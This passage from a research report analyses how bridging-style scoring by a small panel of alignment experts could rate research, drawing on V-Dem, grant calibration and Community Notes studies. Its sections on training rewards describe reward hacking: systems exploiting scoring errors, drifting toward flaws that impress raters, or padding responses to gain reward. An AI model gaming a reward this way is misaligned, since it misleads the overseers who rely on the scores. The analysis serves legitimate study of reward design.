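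So 40 people may be enough. However, the favourable results assume that everyone answers every question, which would mean 2,400 ratings for 60 papers. They also assume a strong trait. If camp variance is half the noise variance, as it roughly is on X, the axis of disagreement explains only a third of the variation left after removing leniency and quality.

### Countries with five experts each

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) has much sparser data than the court. It asks more than 3,000 experts to rate countries on matters that nobody can measure directly, such as whether judges are accountable. *IRT models for expert-coded panel data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2017) examines the ratings for one V-Dem question, on how free a country's citizens are from political killings by the state. For this question, 1,048 experts gave ratings on a five-point scale. The project covers more than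 17,000 country-years, where a country-year is one country in one year. The average expert rated 83 of them, or about 0.5%, so each country-year has about five ratings, almost the same as each of the 60 papers in the example.

Nearly all V-Dem experts rate one main country for every year since 1900. The ratings therefore fall largely into separate national blocks, each with its own experts. This makes countries hard to compare, because a difference between their ratings may reflect the experts' different standards.

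V-Dem uses item response theory (IRT), a family of models from educational testing. In the model, each expert perceives the true level of freedom from killings with some random error, which is larger for less reliable experts. The expert then turns this perception into a rating from 1 to 5 using four personal thresholds. Two experts may agree about what happened in a country and still give it a 3 and a 4, because they draw the line between "occasional" and "isolated" killings in different places. Thresholds are more flexible than the single leniency term in the bridging formula, since an expert can be strict at one end of the scale and generous at the other.

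Few experts' ratings vary enough to determine four thresholds well. V-Dem therefore uses a hierarchical model, which pulls each expert's thresholds toward the average for experts on the same country, and pulls the country averages toward a worldwide one. This works like regularization, except that a poorly measured expert's thresholds default to the country average instead of zero.

V-Dem connects the national blocks through bridge coders, experts who rate more than one country. Some rate a second country for the whole period, and others rate several countries for a single year, usually 2012. If an expert on Germany also rates Canada, the model can compare that person's standards with those of the Canadian specialists, and so compare the two national groups. Each expert rates between 1 and 27 countries, with an average of about two. Marquardt and Pemstein doubt that much more bridging is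 possible, because experts know only so many countries and the project has limited money. Bridging is similarly limited in alignment wherever a specialist in one kind of research can't competently judge another.

Anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases, help make ratings comparable between experts who have no country in common. A vignette might describe a country where police killed two opposition organisers and the government then prosecuted the officers responsible. All the experts read the same facts, so differences in their ratings come mostly from their thresholds, and nobody needs to know a foreign country to take part. The method assumes that experts apply the same standards to invented and real countries, and that they all understand the description in the same way.

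Nobody has true values to check V-Dem's estimates against, so Marquardt and Pemstein tested the models on simulated ratings. They took the average of the real experts' normalised ratings as the truth and kept the real pattern of who rated what. They then generated new ratings, changing how much the experts varied in their standards and reliability from one simulation to the next. When the simulated experts varied a lot, models that allowed for both kinds of variation came closer to the truth than plain averages did. When the experts didn't vary, these models did about as well as averages.

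The most flexible model, with separate thresholds for each expert, worked better when experts varied moderately, but a simple shift up or down for each expert worked better when they varied a lot. In *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys*, Marquardt and Pemstein (2023) repeated the comparison under several assumptions about how experts arrive at their ratings. Hierarchical models again outperformed averages when expert error was large. The hierarchical structure mattered more than the choice of IRT over a rival method.

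V-Dem is the best evidence that a model can improve on averages with only five ratings per item and very patchy coverage. But it estimates one number for each country-year, while a bridging model needs both a quality and a lean for each paper. V-Dem's model would simply class an expert who excuses left-wing governments and is harsh on right-wing ones as unreliable. Each V-Dem expert also gives ten times as many ratings as an expert in the example panel, although 83 country-years from about two countries amount to far fewer than 83 separate judgments. And V-Dem's model can't correct a mistake that all the experts on a country share, as Marquardt and Pemstein acknowledge.

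### Grant proposals with two marks each

A university grant panel is the closest match to the example in ratings per person. In *Calibration with confidence* (2015), MacKay, Kenna and colleagues worked out how to compare proposals when each assessor sees only some of them. Their model treats a mark as the sum of the proposal's true value, the assessor's bias and noise. This is the bridging formula without the u × v term, so it corrects for generous and harsh assessors but not for schools of thought.

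The method compares assessors through the proposals they share. Suppose assessors A and B give proposal 1 marks of 70 and 60, while B and C give proposal 2 marks of 65 and 75. A and C both seem about 10 points more generous than B, so their marks should be comparable even though they share no proposal. If the noise in each mark has a standard deviation of 12 points, the estimated difference between A and B has a standard error of about 17, and the indirect estimate for A and C has one of 24. The method reduces this error by fitting all the marks at once, which combines the direct and indirect comparisons.

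MacKay and colleagues use a number, μ₂, to measure how strongly these chains connect a panel. An organiser can calculate it from the rating plan alone. It is 0 if the panel splits into separate groups and 1 if everyone marks everything. They prove that changing some marks can change the results by at most 1/√μ₂ times as much, with both changes measured relative to their uncertainty. If an organiser randomly assigned each of 40 experts eight of 60 papers and kept the number of ratings per paper even, μ₂ would be about 0.3 and the limit about 1.8. The example panel is therefore connected well enough to correct for leniency, but a high μ₂ doesn't guarantee that the same plan can separate quality from lean.

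MacKay and colleagues also ask assessors how uncertain they are about each mark, and give more weight to marks with less uncertainty. In their grant example, a high-confidence mark counts about nine times as much as a low-confidence one. They warn that this rewards assessors who overstate their confidence. Among alignment experts, it could also move the anchor by giving more influence to a school of thought whose members tend to be more confident.

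The first test of the method used simulated data with 15 assessors and 3,000 items, numbers based on the applied mathematics panel in the UK's 2008 national research assessment. True values and assessors' biases both had a standard deviation of 15 points. With two assessors per item, plain averages had a mean error of about 10 points. Correcting for bias reduced the error to about 6 points with two or three assessors per item, while plain averages needed more than six assessors to do as well. Using the assessors' stated confidence reduced the error by about one more point. Beyond four assessors per item, the calibrated scores improved little.

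Those results depend on how much each simulated assessor marked. With two marks per item, each of the 15 assessors gives 400 marks, enough to estimate their biases almost exactly. The remaining error of about 6 points is roughly what the noise alone would produce.

The test on real data went less well. MacKay and colleagues used data from a university's internal competition, altered to protect confidentiality, in which 11 assessors marked 43 proposals. Each proposal had two marks, so each assessor gave about eight, and only 18% of the possible marks were available. The version without confidence weights estimated that the harshest assessor marked 21 points too low and the most generous 15 points too high. The panel had funded the ten proposals with the highest average marks. Full calibration would have selected only five of those ten.

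It wasn't clear that the calibrated list was right either. The calibrated values had a typical uncertainty of about 8 points, and only 13 points separated the first proposal from the tenth. MacKay and colleagues considered only the top three reasonably certain to belong in the top ten. A statistical comparison of the methods was inconclusive, with plain averaging very slightly ahead. The researchers blamed the competition's design, which gave each proposal too few marks for any method to produce a reliable list.

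The problem would have been even worse for a bridging model, which would have had to estimate 104 numbers from only 86 marks. The example panel's experts do about as much work as these assessors, but each of its 60 papers gets more than five ratings instead of two.

### What data exist on alignment researchers

No one appears to have fitted a bridging model to alignment researchers' ratings or votes, but some existing data could supply part of what such a model needs.

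Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Surveys like this could place people on an axis quite accurately because everyone answers the same questions, just as judges on a court vote on the same cases. But Field surveyed AI experts in general, and many alignment researchers would probably fall into the same cluster, so their disputes about which methods work might not show up. The respondents also gave opinions about AI risk rather than rating research, so their answers can't be used to estimate any paper's quality.

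Readers of research forums vote on particular pieces of work. On LessWrong, where many alignment researchers post, readers vote posts and comments up or down, and can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. The separate agreement vote lets them reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject, which is similar to the purpose of a bridging model. However, LessWrong relies on voters to separate quality from agreement themselves, while a bridging model is meant to infer the difference from patterns of disagreement.

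The forum shows vote totals but not who cast each vote, so only its operators could fit a bridging model to the votes. They would have far more votes than a panel could collect, but many would come from readers with no special expertise, and researchers may mostly read and vote on work from their own school. A bridging score from these votes would show which posts appeal across the forum's readership, and it would need a separate check against expert opinion.

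The share of filled cells is a poor guide to whether a panel has enough data. In the cases below, the simulated grant panel and the example panel both fill about 13% of their tables, but a simulated assessor gives 50 times as many marks as an expert. Only the court model and the proposed expert panel include a term for camps.

| Case | Raters | Items | Cells filled | Ratings per rater | Outcome |
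|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court, 1953–1999 | 29, at most nine at a time | 3,450 cases | At most 31%, nearly all within a term | About 1,070 at most | Precise positions for long-serving justices; accuracy of case scores not tested |
| V-Dem, political killings | 1,048 | More than 17,000 country-years | About 0.5% | 83 | Better than averages in simulations where experts' standards and reliability varied |
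| Simulated grant panel, two marks per item | 15 | 3,000 | 13% | 400 | Average error of about 6 points instead of 10 |
| Real grant panel | 11 | 43 proposals | 18% | About 8 | Only three of the top ten reasonably certain |
| Example alignment panel | 40 | 60 papers | 13% | 8 | Not yet tried |

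## What happens when the noisy score is used as a training reward?

Training an AI system on bridging scores means scoring many of its outputs and making the system more likely to produce outputs like the highest-scoring ones. Some of those outputs score well because they are good and others because of errors in the score, so training encourages both. Nobody appears to have trained a system on alignment researchers' bridging scores, so the evidence comes from statistical theory, experiments with other kinds of scores, and Community Notes data and simulations.

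### Picking the best of many outputs

Suppose an AI system writes 100 papers and we keep the one with the highest score. If quality and scores are normally distributed and correlate at r, the winner's expected quality is about 2.5r standard deviations above average, because the expected maximum of 100 random draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. On X, scores from ten random ratings correlated with later scores at 0.59, and scores from 80 ratings at 0.93. The table shows the winner's expected quality, in standard deviations above average, if scores correlated this strongly with true quality.

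| Papers to choose from | Perfect score | r = 0.93 | r = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

A noisy score still helps, but the system has to write many more papers to get an equally good one. At r = 0.59, it would have to write about 10,000 papers for the top-scoring one to be as good as the top-scoring paper of 100 at r = 0.93. If the noise in one expert's rating is 1.5 times the standard deviation of quality, about five ratings per paper give an r of at most 0.84. At that upper limit, the top-scoring paper of 100 would be about 2.1 standard deviations above average quality.

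The highest-scoring paper also tends to be overrated, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Regularization can correct this on average, but if it shrinks every score by the same proportion, the same paper still ranks first.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items, which was the same in every round. With 16 items, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those items than on new ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The stricter acceptance rules they tried did no better over whole runs than keeping whichever version scored higher.

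When the first and last versions were tested on 64 items that the program had never used for selection, the reported improvement was unbiased on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. An organiser could similarly keep some experts out of training and ask them to rate the final outputs. The organiser could then detect improvements that came from luck, but not errors that both groups of experts share.

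### When a higher score means worse work

The calculation for 100 papers assumes normally distributed errors. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes other distributions as well. With normal errors, the top-scoring candidate keeps getting better as the number of candidates grows, but with Laplace errors, where large errors are more common, the improvement levels off. If extreme errors are common enough, the top-scoring candidate from a very large set is no better than a random pick.

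Even if errors are normally distributed, the highest-scoring output can be worse than a random pick when the errors are largest for poor outputs. This could happen when experts rate research papers. A paper with a hidden flaw may get very low marks from experts who notice it and very high marks from those who don't, while a sound paper gets more consistent marks.

In practice, such failures seem to be uncommon at moderate scale. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model (a model that predicts how good people would find an output), with each reward model choosing among at most 32 responses per prompt. The few failures all involved writing code. In a separate test, one reward model was given answers to maths problems without the questions. It did best when choosing among four answers, and choosing among 256 lowered the share of correct answers by about 6 percentage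 points. All these tasks had checkable answers, so the results may not apply to research that only experts can judge.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons between pairs of responses. A separate, established reward model supplied the comparisons and served as the true standard. In some runs, they made 25% of the labels noisy to imitate disagreement between annotators. Each small model then chose the best of up to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs with noisy labels, the true quality of the chosen responses rose at first and then fell as the number of responses grew.

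An expert who rates eight papers provides at most 28 pairwise comparisons, so the example panel of 40 would provide at most 1,120. That is about a ninth the size of the smallest dataset in the experiment, and the comparisons overlap because they come from only 320 ratings.

### Why training repeats the selection

Khalaf and colleagues cite a result that picking the best of many outputs is, in the limit, equivalent to reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Each round of training starts from a system that earlier rounds have pushed toward high scores, so recurring errors can build up.

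Experts can't read every output during training, so developers would need a reward model to predict the scores. For Community Notes, Li and colleagues propose a reward model that would predict how different types of users would rate a new note. The reward would be the bridging score calculated from those predictions. They warn that maximizing the score alone would make the notes safe and bland. A system that writes research could similarly learn to avoid any claim that a school might dislike. The Pol.is study found no sign that vague statements bridge better, but the people who wrote those statements had not been trained over thousands of rounds to raise a score.

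The reward model would also have to judge work unlike anything the experts rated. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, training changes which outputs a system produces, so accurate predictions on existing comparisons don't guarantee a good result. Suppose 1% of a system's papers contain a flaw that impresses experts and raises a paper's score by two standard deviations. About a third of the top 1% of papers by score would have the flaw, yet a random sample of 60 papers for the experts to rate would more likely than not contain none with it.

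### Why shared errors do more harm

An error that raises every output's score by the same amount doesn't affect which one wins. If each output has its own independent error, some outputs win by luck. This slows improvement but doesn't push training in a consistent direction, because the luck doesn't carry over to similar outputs. If an error raises the scores of all outputs of one kind, it pushes training toward that kind, because every round rewards it again.

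A misplaced anchor causes this sort of error. In the earlier example of 30 experts split 20 to 10, a paper that leaned toward the larger school scored 0.34 standard deviations of quality higher than an equally good paper that leaned the other way. Suppose a system starts with equal numbers of papers leaning each way, with the two groups equally good on average. Each round of training keeps the top-scoring tenth, and the next round's papers lean each way in the same proportions as those kept. If the scores are as noisy as those from about five ratings, 62% of the papers lean toward the larger school after one round and 93% after five.

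More ratings per paper wouldn't prevent this. With perfectly precise scores, the share after one round would be 65%, slightly more than with noisy scores, because no noise would mask the bias. In a single ranking, the bias makes the smaller school lose a modest number of close comparisons, but repeated selection would nearly eliminate its approach.

A reward model can also turn independent errors into shared ones. If a few experts happen to overrate a paper with an unusual structure, the reward model may learn to score that structure too highly everywhere. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds that reward models tend to memorize erroneous patterns in noisy data. Only 320 ratings would provide little evidence to correct such a mistake.

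### How much one expert's taste matters

One person is 2.5% of a panel of 40. But if three experts from each school rate a paper, each of them is a third of their school's raters and determines a sixth of the paper's score. If a school has only ten members on the panel and the schools count equally, each of those members has twice the average influence on the scores overall.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), shows how strong individual tastes can be among qualified people. After a 90-minute session to agree on a rating guide, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to messages about mental health on eight factors, each on a five-point scale. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 depending on the factor, which is similar to or lower than that of a single conference review. The psychiatrists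 disagreed significantly more about responses to suicidal users than about responses concerning ADHD.

One factor was how clearly a response conveyed the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 on this factor, explaining in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A colleague thought it was enough to suggest professional help without claiming to offer therapy. Both views are reasonable, and the interviews suggest that much of the disagreement came from different approaches to clinical work rather than carelessness.

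A bridging model would attribute most of the strict psychiatrist's low marks to general strictness and correct for it. It would not remove the psychiatrist's preference for the reminder unless that preference lined up with the main division between camps. If the other raters didn't mind the reminder, an AI system trained on the scores could get a slightly higher reward by adding it to every response.

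A larger panel reduces the effect of one person's taste. If only one of 40 equally weighted experts gives extra marks for a feature, the average bonus across the panel is a fortieth of what that expert gives. This works only if the organiser spreads the papers widely among the experts. If only one specialist can judge a topic, their taste becomes the standard for that topic.

### How few bad raters can spoil the scores

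In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some raters deliberately mark down good notes. They ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people, with the number of ratings per note and per person distributed as on X. A small share of bad raters had little effect on the algorithm's error rates. When about 12% of raters were bad, the algorithm published none of the good notes, even though the bad raters did not coordinate. X's filter for unreliable raters also stopped working at that point, because it judged raters by verdicts that the bad raters had already shifted.

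Bad raters who targeted only one side's notes could block nearly all the good ones if they made up about 20% of raters. The share needed ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarized the honest raters were and whether they preferred to rate notes from one side. In a panel of 40, 5% to 20% would be two to eight people.

Those percentages come from notes with about 92 ratings each, so they don't translate directly to a small panel. With six randomly chosen experts per paper, even one or two bad raters would affect many papers:

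| Bad raters among 40 | Share of the panel | Papers with at least one | Papers with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 15% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 28% | 2% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 58% | 15% |
| 8 | 20% | 76% | 34% |

Even when all the simulated raters were honest, the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of good notes under favourable conditions, and more than 80% when raters varied widely in leniency. In a smaller simulation where 2,000 people each rated all 2,000 notes, it failed to publish only 1.3%. This suggests that missing ratings cause many of the failures, although the two simulations also used different spreads of note quality.

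Bad raters can also raise scores. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter et al., 2026) used historical X data to estimate how many coordinated ratings would push a note over the "helpful" threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes, or 7.0% under a narrower assumption about the raters. "Lower-quality" here means a bridging score below the median, so some of these notes may have been good. Ten ratings is a small number on X, but it is more than most papers on the example panel would receive in total.

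*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a single dishonest rater can do almost unlimited damage to a system trained with existing methods. This is a worst-case result about learning from preferences, so it doesn't show how much one dishonest expert would harm a bridging score.

### Are named experts safer than anonymous volunteers?

An expert panel doesn't have X's problem with fake accounts. The organiser knows who the experts are, pays them and assigns their papers, so they can't join several times or choose which papers to target. They also have reputations to protect, and the organiser can ask them to explain a surprising mark.

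The percentages from Selvam and colleagues apply to the core model, without the protections X has added. X now recalculates a note's score using only the ratings it requested, and withholds the "helpful" label if that score differs too much from the original. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes at X's parent company, xAI, and helped to introduce this check. An expert panel has a similar protection because the organiser requests every rating.

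Other protections depend on many ratings. X looks for people whose ratings are suspiciously similar, but most pairs of experts on the example panel have rated too few of the same papers for that. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, while papers on the example panel get about five ratings in total.

Experts can still be biased when their identities are known. Alignment researchers may recognise the approach behind an unsigned paper, and their funding or influence may depend on which approaches succeed. They would have more reason to score papers strategically if the scores were used to train the AI systems that will do much of the field's future work. An honest expert who thinks a whole line of research is worthless could affect the scores in the same way as a dishonest one. The model can correct for that opinion if it follows the division between schools, but a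 personal dislike that doesn't follow that division would remain in the scores and affect training.

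## Which models and rating plans get the most from a small pool?

The most important choices for a small panel are how many papers to include, who reads each one, and whether the experts declare their schools, all of which are settled before anyone rates a paper. Changing the statistical model helps less, and some changes that work on X would probably hurt a panel of 40. Nobody has tried these options on alignment experts, so most of the comparison rests on calculations for a panel with 20 experts from each school, each giving eight ratings.

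### How to spend 320 ratings

Rating fewer papers gives each one more ratings but lowers the chance of including an excellent one. The table shows this trade-off, assuming that the noise in one rating is 1.5 times the standard deviation of quality, that each paper's raters are balanced between the schools, and that the organiser knows every expert's leniency and position. The last column is in standard deviations above average quality.

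| Papers | Ratings per paper | Correlation of score with quality | Expected quality of the top-scoring paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 80 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| 53 | 6 | 0.85 | 1.94 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| 32 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.87 |
| 16 | 20 | 0.95 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 40 | 0.97 | 1.39 |

Four to ten ratings per paper work about equally well for finding the best paper. The calculation overstates how well plans with many papers work, because a real panel also requires estimating leniency and positions, and there is less data for this when each paper has few ratings. Six ratings per paper, three from each school, is a sensible compromise.

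Some of the budget can go to linking items, which everyone rates. Two are enough if one clearly appeals to school A and the other appeals about as strongly to school B. The sum of an expert's two marks then shows how lenient they are, and the difference shows where they fall between the two schools. To set up a full plan, the organiser randomly numbers the experts in each school from 1 to 20 and lets j run from 1 to 20, with numbers above 20 starting again at 1.

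| Papers | Raters from school A | Raters from school B | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two linking papers | All 20 | All 20 | 80 |
| Paper j | j, j + 1, j + 3 | j, j + 4, j + 9 | 120 |
| Paper 20 + j | j, j + 4, j + 9 | j + 11, j + 12, j + 14 | 120 |

Paper 1, for example, goes to experts 1, 2 and 4 from school A and experts 1, 5 and 10 from school B. Every expert rates eight papers, and every ordinary paper gets three ratings from each school. Apart from the linking papers, no two experts in the same school share more than one paper, and each expert shares at least one paper with 16 of the 20 experts in the other school. There are 320 ratings for estimating 160 numbers, or two ratings per number, compared with 1.6 in the plan with 60 papers.

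The linking papers use a quarter of the budget, which could otherwise cover 13 more papers. They mainly provide information about the experts' positions. If camp variance is half the noise variance and the two papers lean twice as strongly as usual, the linking papers alone give a reliability of about 0.8 for each expert's position. Choosing them requires some knowledge of the field, since an uncontroversial pair would show only how lenient each expert is. Short invented abstracts, similar to V-Dem's vignettes, would take less time to read, but they would work only if experts judge them as they judge real work.

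If the organiser already knows everyone's school, a second round is probably a better use of those 80 ratings. The panel could first give each of 60 papers four ratings, two from each school, and then rate the top eight another ten times each. Under the assumptions of the first table, this raises the winner's expected quality to about 2.1, from 1.94 for the best single-round plan. However, the process takes longer, and a good paper could drop out after two unlucky marks. The finalists would also tend to be papers both schools like, so their ratings would reveal little about where each rater stands between the schools.

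*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a real process with a similar structure. Between April and July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders wrote statements and voted on a sample of each other's, and an algorithm filled in the missing votes. The organisers picked statements likely to bridge the sides, used language models to combine them into clearer ones, and put those to a final vote. Each resulting statement had the support of at least 84% of participants on every side. The project had no control group, so it doesn't show how much the final vote improved the selection.

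### Fixing positions from declared schools

An organiser who knows the experts' schools can enter their positions directly, as 1 for school A and −1 for school B. With 200 papers, this reduces the numbers to estimate from 476 to 438, which is still far more than 320 ratings can determine. The一reduction is 38 rather than 40, the number of positions entered, because the zero and scale of the axis were already set by convention. In the plan with 42 papers, the count falls from 160 to 122.

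The more valuable gain is that the positions no longer contain estimation error. An expert's surprising mark for a paper can't shift that expert's position and so make the mark look less surprising. The organiser also chooses the anchor openly instead of letting the penalties determine it. The calculation is easier too, because once the positions are fixed, the loss has a single minimum, which any standard regression program will find.

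All of this depends on labeling each rater's school correctly. If one of a paper's three "school B" raters actually thinks like school A, the score moves toward school A's opinion by a third of the paper's lean. If camp variance is half the noise variance, that shift is about 0.24σ for a typical paper, a little over half the standard error of 0.41σ from six ratings.

How accurate do labels have to be? If a share e of them is wrong, equally in both schools, the labels' reliability is (1 − 2e)². Comparing this with the reliability of positions estimated from ratings, as calculated earlier for 60 papers, gives the error rate at which labels stop being better:

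| Camp variance / noise variance | Reliability of estimated positions | Labels are better if fewer than this share are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 4% |

Labels help most when the schools differ only mildly, because the ratings then give the least information about which school each rater belongs to. When the schools differ sharply, the ratings can be enough to place the raters, and using labels with a few errors does more harm than good. The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of labels, because the reliabilities for estimated positions were optimistic.

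Many experts won't fit either label, but a questionnaire can place them anywhere between 1 and −1. All 40 people answer the same questions, so there are none of the gaps found in a table of ratings. This method assumes that the disputes covered by the questions are the ones that affect ratings. But someone who doubts that AI systems can safely automate alignment research may still rate a well-executed experiment on the subject highly.

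### Scores without a model

When raters are labeled by school and assignment is balanced, the bridging score is close to the average of the two schools' mean marks. A stricter score uses the lower of the two means. Konya and colleagues, who expected unequal turnout from the different sides, ranked statements by the lowest rate of agreement in any group.

The lower average has a bias that matters in small samples. Even if both schools think equally well of a paper, noise will push one average below the other, and the score always takes the lower one. On average, it falls short of the true value by σ/√(πk), where k is the number of raters from each school:

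| Raters per school | Average shortfall with σ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.18 |

A paper with three raters per school therefore scores 0.15 lower on average than an equally good paper with ten. Giving every paper the same number of raters removes that gap, but still favors papers that divide the schools. When the schools really disagree, noise rarely changes which average is lower, so the shortfall almost disappears. Take a paper that both schools would rate 6 in the long run, and another that they would rate 5.8 and 6.8. With three raters per school, the first scores 5.67 on average and the second 5.76. The second ranks higher even though its lower long-run rating is 5.8 rather than 6, which defeats the purpose of the score.

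Adding groups makes this worse. With four schools and three raters in each, the shortfall for a paper that all of them rate equally is 0.59. Konya and colleagues had a related problem when they divided people by age, gender and religiosity as well as by side, because a bad prediction for one subgroup could eliminate a good statement. So they also fitted the Community Notes model and accepted statements that did well on either measure.

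Pol.is uses a different formula, called group-informed consensus. According to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, it multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement. If 80% of each school would approve of a paper, the true product is 0.64, and the observed product averages 0.64 with any number of independent raters. The lower of the two observed rates averages only 68% with three raters per school and 73% with ten. The product therefore avoids the lower rate's bias against papers with few raters.

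Multiplying approval rates has other weaknesses on a panel this small. It requires yes-or-no votes, which discard most of the information in a mark out of ten. With three voters per school, the product can take only seven values, so many of the 40 papers would tie. Strong support from one school also makes up for weak support from the other. For example, rates of 90% and 50% give the same 0.45 as 67% from both. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* mentions a variant that adds the product of the two disapproval rates. This variant finds papers on which the schools agree, but it would be a bad reward because it also gives a high score to work that both schools reject.

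The average of the two schools' averages is the better default for ranking papers with a small panel. With six raters, its standard error is 0.41σ, compared with 0.48σ for the lower average when the schools agree, and it is not biased downward. Anyone who wants to penalize divisive papers can report the gap between the schools next to the score.

### Priors, and rewards that allow for uncertainty

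Every penalty in the loss, including the one on quality, amounts to a prior belief that the values are near zero. Community Notes can use weak priors because most of its estimates are based on many ratings. On a small panel, the priors affect the estimates much more, so choosing them carefully matters more.

The earlier rule sets each weight to the noise variance divided by the variance of the quantity being estimated. With a noise ratio of 1.5, the weight for quality is 2.25. At the 2014 NeurIPS conference, the variance of leniency was about a fifth of the noise variance, which suggests a weight of about 5 for leniency. If positions are fixed at 1 and −1 and camp variance is half the noise variance, the weight for lean is 2. The Community Notes weights of 0.15 and 0.03 are much smaller, and a panel using them would treat a lot of noise as real differences between papers.

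The same penalty weight can also have a different effect when copied from one program to another. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that X's code adds up the squared errors over all ratings, so a penalty matters less as an item's ratings accumulate. Some software averages the errors instead. On a panel with 320 ratings, a weight of 0.15 used with an average has the same effect as a weight of 48 used with a sum. A paper with six ratings would then keep only 11% of its average adjusted rating.

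A Bayesian fit can use more specific priors. For example, it can centre the prior for each expert's position on their school's average, as already suggested for newcomers, and allow for individual differences. If positions within a school have a standard deviation of 0.5 and camp variance is half the noise variance, an expert's school label carries about as much weight as eight of their ratings. Wrong labels then do less damage, because the expert's ratings can partly correct them. This assumes the organiser has guessed the spread within schools about right, and 40 people's ratings give only a rough check on that guess.

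The Bayesian fit gives a range for each score rather than a single value. With a noise ratio of 1.5, the standard deviation of the uncertainty about a paper's quality is 0.73 after two ratings, 0.52 after six and 0.23 after forty. A developer could use the lower end of the range as the training reward, so that a system gains little from papers that few experts have read. If paper X has two ratings averaging 2 above expectation and paper Y has six averaging 1.2, the best estimates are 0.94 for X and 0.87 for Y. But there is a 10% chance that X's quality is below 0.01 and a 10% chance that Y's is below 0.20, so a reward based on these lower values would be higher for Y.

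Taking the lower end of each score's uncertainty range changes almost nothing in the balanced plan. Every ordinary paper has six ratings with the same split, so the method subtracts the same amount from each and the order stays the same. The method matters only when uncertainty varies between papers, and the most important case is probably a reward model that scores papers no expert has rated. Giving unfamiliar work a low reward could keep training from drifting toward outputs that the model overrates, but it would also discourage original research, which is unfamiliar by definition.

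The uncertainty range normally takes the anchor, or neutral point, as given, although ratings can't determine it, and ignores mistakes that all the experts share. The first omission is easy to fix by including uncertainty about the neutral point. If the organiser thinks it could be off by about 0.25 in either direction, the uncertainty for a paper with a lean of 1 rises from 0.52 to 0.58 with six ratings, and from 0.23 to 0.34 with forty. More ratings can't remove the added uncertainty. Using the lower end of this wider range penalizes papers with a strong lean. This resembles the requirement of approval from both sides that Gamba and colleagues discuss, but without a sharp cutoff.

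### Should some experts count for more?

If some experts judge more accurately than others, giving them more weight ought to produce better scores from the same number of ratings. Goyal and colleagues do this by adding a number ρ, the rater's quality sensitivity, to the formula:

r = c + b + ρ × q + u × v + noise

A rater with ρ = 1 responds to quality as the ordinary model assumes, and one with ρ = 0 doesn't respond to it at all. The method subtracts leniency and the camp effect from each rater's ratings, then checks how closely what remains follows the estimated quality of the notes. It then recalculates quality, giving more weight to raters who follow it closely, and repeats the cycle five times. A penalty keeps ρ near 1 unless the data support a different value.

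On X, the new model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the standard one to reach the same accuracy, measured against each model's own later estimates. The researchers' theory implies a smaller gain. Weighting raters equally should inflate the variance of a score by the variance of ρ divided by its squared mean. That is only 3% or 4% for the values fitted on X, where the middle 80% of raters lie between 0.79 and 1.21. The fitted values understate the true spread, which makes this predicted gain too low, but part of the measured saving may only reflect the new model's estimates settling sooner.

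Simulations with known quality avoid that problem. The new model raised the correlation with true quality from 0.90 to 0.93 when 30% of raters ignored quality, but both models were at about 0.95 when everyone was honest. The method mainly protects against careless or hostile raters, and an organiser who picks 40 experts by name should have few of those.

It also needs far more ratings per person than a panel collects. Split-half reliability was 0.33 among people with 20 to 50 ratings, and extrapolating with the standard formula for test length gives roughly 0.2 at eight ratings. Most of the differences between experts' weights would then be due to chance, unless the penalty were strong enough to make all the weights nearly equal. Goyal and colleagues' penalty wouldn't be strong enough, because they scale it with the average number of ratings per person. At eight ratings, it would pull weights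 toward 1 about as hard as it does for a typical X rater with 109, even though eight ratings provide much weaker evidence.

Goyal and colleagues expect people on X who spot an error that everyone else missed to regain influence once later ratings prove them right. An expert on a panel that rates each paper once can't regain influence this way, because there are no later ratings.

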